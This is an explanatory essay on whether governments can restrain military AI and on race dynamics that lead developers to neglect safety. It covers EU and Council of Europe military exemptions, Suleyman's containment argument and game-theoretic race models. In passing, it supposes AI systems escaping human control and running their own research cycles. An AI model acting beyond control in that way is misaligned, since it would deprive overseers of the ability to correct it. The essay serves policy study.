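# Whether states can restrain military AI, and whether the race to build AI leaves safety neglected

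## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies and pick out targets. Outside the military, a few companies compete to build general-purpose AI systems, and the United States government treats that competition as a contest with China. Researchers and officials disagree about whether anyone can slow either development or make it safer. Much of the disagreement is about two claims.

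The claim about governments is that military AI programmes show that states cannot or will not restrain AI. The claim about competition is that rivalry leads companies and states to spend less on safety than they would choose if they could act together. In both claims, restraint means any limit on developing or using AI that an actor keeps even though breaking it would bring an advantage, so a promise not to build something that nobody wants to build does not count.

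If competition weakens safety, no competitor can easily repair the damage alone, so an authority outside the competition has to do it. For companies that authority is a government, but military AI is evidence that governments will not act. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, made both points in a 2024 talk. According to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*, he argued that only governments are powerful enough to make the big companies pay for safety experiments, and that AI regulations always exempt military uses. The remedy would then depend on the same governments that exempt themselves, though a state that exempts its own army might still regulate companies.

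### Military AI and frontier AI

Military AI is AI used by armed forces, for any purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, lists autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, adds administrative uses: payroll, accounting and the promotion of personnel.

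The best-known example of decision support is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It merges data from many sources and presents officers with options. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them during the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

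Target recognition is one of Maven's functions. Software trained on millions of labelled images detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite pictures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes on the operator's screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. A person still has to decide what to do about each marked object.

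An autonomous weapon removes that later decision, because once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure something such as heat, shape or speed, and the weapon fires when the readings match a general "target profile". The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A close-in weapon system, the rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against incoming missiles, can work this way, usually with a human supervisor who can stop it. A land mine also works this way, though it contains no AI. Autonomous weapons and military AI therefore overlap only partly, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven.

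Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Military AI is defined by who uses it, so a frontier model can also be military AI. OpenAI, one of the leading developers, dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. The main worries about the two differ. People fear that a targeting system will mistake a school for a barracks, or that officers will approve its suggestions too readily. With frontier AI, some researchers fear systems that nobody can control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which works only in specific domains. They write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and the still more capable superintelligence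 that might follow.

### Why both sides move fast

The claim about competition rests on an old idea, the collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, define it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest not to.

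Suppose two developers, A and B, are building similar systems. Each can either move fast or be careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying release if the tests go badly. The table shows both developers' scores for each outcome, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

| | B is careful | B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
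| A moves fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful too and 4 for moving fast, because it reaches the market first. If B moves fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for moving fast. A gets one point more by moving fast in either case, so its best choice doesn't depend on what B does. B is in the same position, so both move fast and get 2 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had been careful. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

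Goodwill does not solve this problem. Even if B promises to be careful and A believes it, A still gains by moving fast. Changing the scores would help. Suppose a regulator fines anyone who moves fast 1.5 points. The 4 falls to 2.5 and the 2 falls to 0.5, so being careful now scores higher whatever the other developer does (3 against 2.5, or 1 against 0.5). Both developers are then careful, neither is fined, and each scores 3, which is more than they got without the regulator. Here, a "common rule" means a limit like this one, which binds every competitor at once. A developer can race now and later ask for a common rule without contradicting itself.

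The same table applies to states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous strike drones. In this scenario, if both states keep to a verifiable limit, they have rough military parity and a lower risk of accidental escalation. A state that accelerates alone gains a decisive advantage in the air. If both accelerate, they spend heavily on weapons and are worse off than under the limit, but each is less vulnerable than if only its rival had accelerated.

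Researchers dispute whether real AI competition has these payoffs. The payoff of 4 depends on a large prize for coming first, and Askell and colleagues concede that first-mover advantages are sometimes weak or absent. It also depends on the winner being able to enjoy the prize. If haste produces a system that escapes control, the winner suffers along with everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) therefore gives each side 5 points when neither races, but only 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side left behind. With these payoffs, a side does best by not racing if the other side doesn't race, and it races only because it fears that the other will. This pattern is called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

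A small change to the first table shows how much this matters. If the 4 becomes 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same, and A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, then care is worth 1 + 2*p* to A and speed is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. Care is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B, which made no difference in the original table. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that either pattern can arise between two states, depending partly on how heavily they weigh the harm of losing control against the value of winning.

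### Four terms from the same example

If A and B are states that play the game again every year, they are in an arms race when each adds weapons because the other did, and so both arm faster than they otherwise would. Britain and Germany had one in battleships before 1914. A state's score depends heavily on its strength relative to its rival's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times the rival's capability, where ψ is a number that measures the rivalry. As long as ψ is above zero, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, even if its own capability has not shrunk.

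This can happen even if neither state is aggressive. A may move fast only to avoid the 1, with no interest in the 4. B sees only that A is moving fast, and has to consider that A may be after the 4. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so they respond in kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the dilemma is especially strong in technological competition, because talk of a race justifies the behaviour that makes rivals feel insecure.

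Among companies, the usual term is "race to the bottom", in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or may. As Askell and colleagues describe it, one company cuts its spending on safety to gain speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own spending to recover their places. The ranking may end up much the same, but every company's products are riskier. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not all do this. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level.

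The table only has scores for A and B, but other people can get hurt too. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the fault endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it is an externality. Without externalities, a race between companies might not concern anyone else, and it could even be welcome, as when a price war hurts the firms in it but saves their customers money. With externalities, an agreement among the racers may not be enough, because A and B could both be careful, collect their 3 points, and still be less careful than the pedestrians would like.

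### Three meanings of "unable"

The imaginary regulator solved the problem with a fine, but could have failed in three different ways. People who say that governments cannot restrain AI often do not distinguish between the three.

A government may lack the power to enforce rules on AI companies. Askell and colleagues note that these companies can generally move to another country easily, so strict national rules may lead regulators to compete for them. The lack of power is more obvious between states, since no authority above the United States and China can fine them.

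A regulator may also lack the information to tell how risky a system is, and will then be too strict or too lax. A fine for haste does not work if the regulator cannot tell hasty work from careful work. Between states, the difficulty is verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Planes and missiles can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count. Tests of what an AI system can do are also imprecise. Roussel and colleagues treat verification as a separate obstacle, since a halt to the most advanced AI might be in each state's interest and still fail because nobody could check it.

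Finally, a government may have the means and the knowledge to act but lack the will. The military exemptions that Hinton complains of look like an example, because the legislators could have left them out. Other evidence is ambiguous. Vergun reports that by November 2023, 47 states had endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Its ten measures include rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but none is legally binding. States may have been unwilling to bind themselves, or they may have seen no way of checking one another's compliance and agreed on what they could.

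A state that refuses to hold back alone reveals little about what it wants. In the first table, A prefers mutual care to mutual haste but still moves fast. Refusing a common rule that it could verify would be much stronger evidence that a state lacks the will for restraint.

### Four positions

Four positions recur in the debate, and some people hold more than one of them.

The first claim, made by Hinton, is that defence departments will not let governments rule out lethal autonomous weapons, so states cannot be relied on to restrain AI where it gives them an advantage.

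The second claim is that developers who race neglect safety and need cooperation or outside rules to do better. Askell and colleagues make this claim about companies, and Rendall and colleagues extend it to states.

Others hold that falling behind is the greater danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

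The remaining position is that states can partly limit military AI. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people and restricting all others. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang expects geopolitics to obstruct comprehensive regulation but thinks narrower measures are both possible and necessary.

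## The case that states cannot restrain military AI

Geoffrey Hinton's case against relying on governments starts with the military exemptions in AI regulations. Asked in Toronto in June 2024 whether politicians were capable of dealing with the dangers of AI, he said that it depended on the country, and that party politics had more or less paralysed the United States. In the countries that are writing rules, he said, the regulations "always have a little clause" that exempts military uses, and so "defense departments won't allow governments to rule out lethal autonomous weapons", as Web Summit quotes him.

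According to this argument, governments that regulate AI leave out its military uses because their defence departments insist. A government that cannot overrule its own defence department will not ban autonomous weapons. The argument then draws a general conclusion about governments, that if they cannot ban even a machine that hunts people, nobody should expect them to restrain any other AI that gives them an advantage.

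Anyone can check whether the laws contain such a clause, but it is harder to find out whether defence departments put it there. In the remarks Web Summit reports, Hinton offered no evidence that they did. He repeated the point about European law in a podcast interview, Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, and called the clause "crazy". By June 2026, however, he was describing military AI as "more complicated than I used to think", according to *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026).

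### The clause in the European texts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI outright and places duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor (Council of the European Union, 2024). It also exempts systems that nobody sells or operates in the EU, if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. An example would be a foreign targeting program that sends its results to a European headquarters.

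Hinton is therefore right about the core case. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk civilian system to identify foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics set in advance. Taylor Wessing, an international law firm, points out that the system's operators must be able to interpret what it does and intervene. A company that builds targeting software only for armies has none of these duties under the Act, nor any lighter military ones in their place. The Act's outright bans do not apply to it either.

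The word "exclusively" matters, though. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, works through the mixed cases.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armies | No |
| A company sells one system to both armies and police forces | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but an army may still use it outside the Act |
| An army takes up a system made for civilians, modified or not | Not to the army's use |
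| A police force or aid agency borrows a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the borrower must make it comply |

A company that wants to sell the same system for civilian and military use therefore has to meet the civilian standard, so some of the Act's testing also covers military software. Taylor Wessing says that the Act will apply in "any dual-use scenario". This is right about the seller but too broad, because the army's own use stays exempt.

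The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how it works in practice. It changed other parts of Article 2, but the wording of the military exemption is unchanged in Holistic AI's copy of the amended text, *Article 2*.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and focuses on human rights. Its AI convention is a treaty, also from 2024, and countries outside Europe, including the United States, Israel and Japan, took part in negotiating it. Article 3(4) excludes defence in one sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). The exemption for national security is optional. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that those activities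 respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions, but it may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". The clause is wide, since it covers companies as well as state agencies. But under the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, security measures that interfere with human rights must still have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. According to the report, the treaty also covers dual-use systems insofar as people intend to use them for purposes other than national security. The defence clause has no such conditions.

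Hinton's "always" is a little too strong. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set safety requirements for federal agencies that, according to Taylor Wessing, extended to defence applications. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later, so it does little to weaken Hinton's case.

### Suleyman's containment argument

Hinton criticizes what governments choose to put into law. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, gives reasons to think they would struggle to restrain AI even if they tried. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, is about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Its central term is containment, which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines as the ability to "control, limit,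 and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. Containment demands much more than restraint, which a state can show by keeping one limit on one weapon.

He begins with inventors who lost control of their inventions. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music. The makers of refrigerators did not set out to damage the ozone layer. (The refrigerators are an awkward example for a pessimist. Governments later agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible, so the technology escaped its makers without escaping states.)

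*The Coming Wave* argues that four features make the new technologies harder to contain than the old ones, according to a review of the book by Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), a US Army research scientist and an Army colonel. The technologies have an asymmetric impact, evolve extremely fast, have many uses, and are increasingly autonomous.

Asymmetric impact means that a few people can do harm that used to take many. According to *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, disrupting the global order once required a massive build-up of weapons or industry, but the disruption might now come from a local lab or a laptop. This makes arms control harder. A treaty among five states is enough to control a weapon that only they can build, but if thousands of groups can build it, the weapon would spread even if all five states kept their word.

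AI changes so quickly that it is hard to write a limit that lasts. Suleyman thinks falling costs drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do, so a limit that works because the technology is expensive gets weaker every year. If diplomats take five years to agree on a definition, it may describe systems that nobody builds any more.

A technology with many uses is harder to give up. A state that gives up land mines loses only land mines, but a state that gives up software for finding vehicles in satellite pictures also loses a way to count cars after a flood. Autonomy also makes restraint harder, because much of the law of war works by giving orders to people, and an order to hold fire has little effect if the machine can fire without a person. Suleyman expects AI systems to run their own cycles of research and development as well, which would leave fewer people in the process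 for a government to instruct.

The four features fit some kinds of military AI better than others. The laptop example describes a cheap drone with downloaded recognition software fairly well, but it describes frontier AI poorly. Only a small number of companies build frontier AI, at enormous cost, so a government at least knows which companies to approach.

Suleyman also thinks the motives for building these technologies are too numerous to remove one by one. The book lists rivalry between states, profit, a research culture that rewards publication, the wish to solve problems such as climate change, and ego. Most of this would continue even if an army stopped buying AI, and some of it doesn't depend on rivalry. According to Issues in Science and Technology, people adopt AI because it is useful, their use drives development and lowers costs, and lower costs bring in more users.

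Suleyman argues that the technologies states would have to restrain also weaken those states. In his book, cyberattacks, forged videos and lost jobs strain governments that many citizens already distrust, while cheap and powerful tools shift power towards smaller groups. Khooshabeh and Underwood accept much of this. They foresee a "sweeping democratization of power" that no state could reasonably expect to contain alone.

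Suleyman nevertheless ends hopefully. His first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but his penultimate one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible", and he then offers ten steps toward containment. Several of them need capable states: export controls to gain time, governments that build technology themselves, and a treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons.

Both reviews object to Suleyman's reliance on the nation-state. Khooshabeh and Underwood ask why he chose it to achieve ends "so clearly counter to state power". They argue that a world divided into sovereign states leads to competition, but that states could choose détente, and that containment has to be international. The options they mention range from a world government to smaller sacrifices of state power. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any conceivable nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous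 AI development everywhere. They wonder whether Suleyman suffers from "pessimism aversion", his own term for avoiding gloomy conclusions. He partly concedes the point when he writes that there is "no functional 'we'" to fix what technology breaks, and he proposes building one.

This objection weakens the case for Suleyman's remedy, but it gives no reason to think that states can restrain military AI. If containment needs strong states and the technology is weakening them, the outlook is worse than he admits. The alternative that Khooshabeh and Underwood prefer would require governments to give up some sovereignty, and both European texts suggest that they are least willing to do so in defence.

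Hinton and Suleyman both argue that states cannot restrain military AI, though their reasons seem to conflict. In Hinton's account, the defence department is strong enough to avoid legal limits. In Suleyman's, the state is too weak to control what happens on its own territory. Both could be true of the same government, which might defeat its parliament's attempts to restrict it and still fail to keep drone software off the internet. But stronger states would help with the problem Suleyman describes and might worsen the one Hinton describes.

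### Software that both sides can see and neither can read

AI's many uses make the security dilemma worse because they make a rival's preparations harder to interpret. A battleship is plainly for fighting, but a data centre may be forecasting the weather, sorting an army's spare parts or ranking targets. Its owner can switch between these uses without any new construction.

Khooshabeh and Underwood want more cooperation, but their article shows how natural it is to suspect a rival's civilian AI work. Writing in an American military journal, they ask readers to consider what adversaries could unleash on the battlefield, and one of their examples is the number of AI papers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Academic papers are among the most civilian kinds of AI work, and a Chinese officer could view American papers with the same suspicion.

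The trust dilemma from the previous section shows how much this matters. In that dilemma, being careful was the better choice for A only if A put the chance of B being careful above two thirds. Suppose A and B are states, and A at first puts that chance at 60 per cent, which is slightly too low.

Suppose first that the weapon is a battleship. A careful state has a 90 per cent chance of showing no build-up, and a state that is moving fast has only a 10 per cent chance (these numbers are invented too). If A sees no new ships, then by Bayes' rule the chance that B is careful rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93 per cent. A can then safely be careful, and if B reasons the same way there is no race.

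When the weapon is software, careful states and fast ones both build data centres, train models and publish papers, because both want the civilian benefits. If A would see the same activity in either case, it learns nothing by watching. Its estimate stays at 60 per cent, at which care is worth 2.2 to A and speed is worth 2.3, so A moves fast. The two states have the same payoffs and suspicions as before, but they race because they lack the evidence that would have reassured them.

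The example exaggerates, because a rival can also study the contracts armies sign, the exercises they hold and the doctrine they publish. Even weak evidence could be enough. To get from 60 per cent to two thirds, A needs a sign that is only a third more likely to come from a careful state than from a fast one. Much therefore depends on verification, and on whether the trust dilemma is the right model, because in a prisoner's dilemma A would move fast even if it could read all of B's code.

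### From exemption to incapacity

The security dilemma gives states a reason to keep military AI free of limits. The European exemptions could be evidence that states cannot limit it, but the exemptions also have a more mundane explanation.

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security solely to each member state, and adds that defence policy has its own chapter in that treaty. The Act is mainly a law about the EU's internal market, so a ban on a class of weapons would have been out of place in it. According to Taylor Wessing, a European Parliament report of January 2021 urged an EU framework that would prohibit autonomous lethal systems and require meaningful human control over military AI. The Parliament wanted a ban but lacked the power to impose one, which is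 roughly the reverse of what Hinton describes.

The Council of Europe's exemption has even less to do with AI. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the wording from the Council's 1949 Statute, which puts national defence outside the Council's remit, so no defence department had to fight for the exemption in 2024.

Treaty limits do not explain everything in the AI Act, however. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, finds that the national security exception went against earlier EU case law and that negotiators settled it only in the final stages. The exception therefore looks more like a bargain than a legal necessity. This fits Hinton's suspicion that somebody insisted, but it does not show that a defence department did, and the analysis is more about national security than armies.

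Military AI that is exempt from the AI Act is still subject to international law. The recital gives this as a reason for the exemption, describing international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. These rules apply whether a soldier, a program or both pick the target. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that are party to the protocol to review any new weapon they develop or acquire to determine whether international law would prohibit its use.

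This reply is partly right, but humanitarian law and the AI Act serve different purposes. Humanitarian law mostly governs how an army uses a system. It does not set an error rate for target recognition or require a maker to keep test records that an outsider can inspect. A weapons review comes closer, but each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the result, and lawyers can dispute whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon. Taylor Wessing adds that secrecy makes military AI hard to scrutinise from outside, and that compliance with the resolutions and guidelines is voluntary.

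Hinton's inference has a further gap. The AI Act would have bound only European armies, and a state's refusal to hold back alone is weak evidence about whether it would accept a common rule. Evidence on that question has to come from negotiations such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

Part of Hinton's argument still holds. The treaties explain why Brussels did not regulate armies, but national governments wrote those treaties and remain free to regulate armies themselves. Some governments have adopted policies that the military applies to itself. The British Ministry of Defence has an internal rulebook for its AI, Joint Service Publication 936, with ethical assessments and tiers of risk. The Pentagon has its own principles for responsible AI. These are real limits, and some may well constrain the military in practice. But the ministry that wants the weapon also writes the rules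 and judges whether it has followed them, and a new government can drop them without asking a legislature. According to Taylor Wessing, the Trump administration has already disavowed the American-led declaration on responsible military AI.

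## The case that racing developers neglect safety

The claim about competition concerns developers who want to be careful but must decide how careful they can be while others try to overtake them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, models this decision mathematically. Much of the later work on AI races cites it, including that of Askell and colleagues and Rendall and colleagues.

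### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

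Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. This matters more when μ is small. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only 1 point, while skill alone can separate the teams by 10. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can beat a fully careful rival by abandoning its precautions.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it fails, the disaster harms every developer in the race. The other developers' precautions do not affect the outcome, because nobody switches on their systems.

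A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

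Every team in this model wants the winner to be safe. The only downside of safety is that it can set a team back in the race, since the model includes no financial costs and no penalty for finishing late. Any neglect of safety in the results therefore comes from the race itself.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and is choosing its safety level, *s*.

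The laggard can still win if it takes fewer precautions than the leader. To make up a gap of Δ, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. If it does so, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

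The most safety the leader can choose and still win is thus its lead divided by enmity. If this is more than 1, the leader can win while being completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, as does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.05. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − 0.8) × 0.25, also 0.05, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, and its AI has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

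If the leader tries to be more careful, with a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can win with a level just under 0.4. That gives the laggard an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.12 if it stays behind. The leader then cuts its safety slightly to regain the lead, the laggard cuts its own in response, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. If enmity is only 0.4, the leader stops at 0.5.

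| Enmity (with a lead of 0.2) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs in the race (leader, laggard) | Expected payoffs if both are fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25, 0.05 | 1, 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.8 |

### What the teams would choose together

The last column of the table shows how much the teams lose by racing. If both could bind themselves to full safety, the leader would still win, because its lead in capability would be the same. At an enmity of 0.8, each team would expect to gain four times as much as it does from racing.

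Underinvestment here means that competitors put less into safety than they would if they could make one binding decision together. In the first row of the table, the teams would jointly choose 1 but the winner chooses 0.25, a shortfall of 0.75.

In the model, companies would jointly choose full safety only because delay costs them nothing. Real companies lose revenue while they test, so even a united industry would stop testing at some point. The public might want longer testing, because the companies would weigh their own losses and not those of bystanders. A company can therefore be more careless than the public wants without underinvesting in this sense. If a developer with no rivals released a dangerous system, competition would not be the cause.

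The table also shows who has a reason to break an agreement. When both teams are fully safe, the leader is already winning and has nothing to gain. The laggard could drop its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect about 0.8 instead of 0.2. An agreement would need to bind the laggard above all. (The pattern has some support from people as well as algebra: in the laboratory game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.)

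One way to reduce the temptation is to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, a promise by every developer to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that the winner in the example has to give away half of its prize, and that both teams mind money going to charity half as much as they mind it going to a rival (0.4 against 0.8). By their formula, the effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the leader can then sustain a safety level of 0.4. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.32, even though it has promised away half the prize, and the laggard's rises from 0.05 to 0.16.

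Bova and colleagues find that developers gain from joining such a clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. But they note that a company with the most powerful AI in the world may be able to ignore its promise.

### More teams, closer rivals

With more than two teams, the leader's safety still depends only on its lead over the team in second place. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink that lead. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is 1, that is a third for two teams, a sixth for five and a tenth for nine.

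Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk of disaster, over all the capabilities that the teams might draw. With μ at 1, it yields these figures:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.8 | 59% | 79% |
| Enmity 0.4 | 35% | 60% |

Going from two teams to five does about as much harm as doubling the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to address the number of teams.

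In practice, mergers have drawbacks. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, accept that one responsible developer might be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. But they note that a few dominant companies would earn higher profits and could corner the supply of chips and skilled people, so they might build more powerful systems sooner than many smaller firms could. Dominant companies are also better placed to influence regulators. The model's figures don't reflect any of this, because each team's capability is fixed from the start and a merger can't increase it.

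### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's.

The figures below apply their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

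| Average risk of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 (recklessness can outweigh skill) | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| μ = 3 (skill matters more) | 0% | 12% | 24% |

Ignorance improves safety because it gives teams less reason to cut corners. When μ is 1, a team that knows nothing gains one percentage point in its chance of winning for every 0.01 of safety it gives up, and it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. A team that knows its rival is slightly ahead can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. Knowledge can also make a team safer by showing that it is far ahead, but safety cannot go above 1, which limits how much a big lead helps.

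Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and the level of enmity. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a dangerous winner is possible only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very rare as μ grows. When teams know everyone's capability, danger can arise if the top two teams are close in capability, which stays fairly common. With less enmity and a low μ, full information is safer.

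Extra teams can even reduce the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent.

Later work makes the finding look less general. In the original model, the higher score always wins, even by a narrow margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology, where a larger lead makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead is nearly decisive. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden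 capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

The finding is compatible with the trust dilemma because the two involve different kinds of information. In the trust dilemma, A raced because it could not tell whether B was being careful, whereas in this model the danger comes from knowing B's capability. An inspector who checks a developer's safety work may be unable to avoid learning about its capability too. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy interferes with building trust and so makes agreements harder to reach.

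### Why companies usually take care

Askell and colleagues credit the market, liability and regulation with keeping drug companies careful, although those companies also profit from speed. To explain how, they assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as something close to a worst case. Even such a company normally has three reasons to make safe products.

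Customers, liability and regulation all give companies reasons to make their products safe. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, and a company that sells dangerous products will also lose its reputation. A company that has to compensate the people it injures will spend money to avoid injuring them. Regulators can ban a carelessly made product or fine its maker. In a perfectly informed market, companies would invest as much in safety as society would want.

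Askell and colleagues think all three are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge a large AI model, which even its makers struggle to explain, any more than passengers can judge the software in an aircraft. Waiting to see which products cause accidents works tolerably well for toasters, but it is a bad way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures. The company may not know how dangerous its product is either, and if it is overconfident, it will spend too little on safety even when its customers would pay for more.

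Liability fails when harm is spread thinly, when it exceeds what the company can pay, or when it falls on people not yet born, who cannot sue. If AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less, no court can say which company owes what to whom. Suppose instead that a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would not pay $200 million to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

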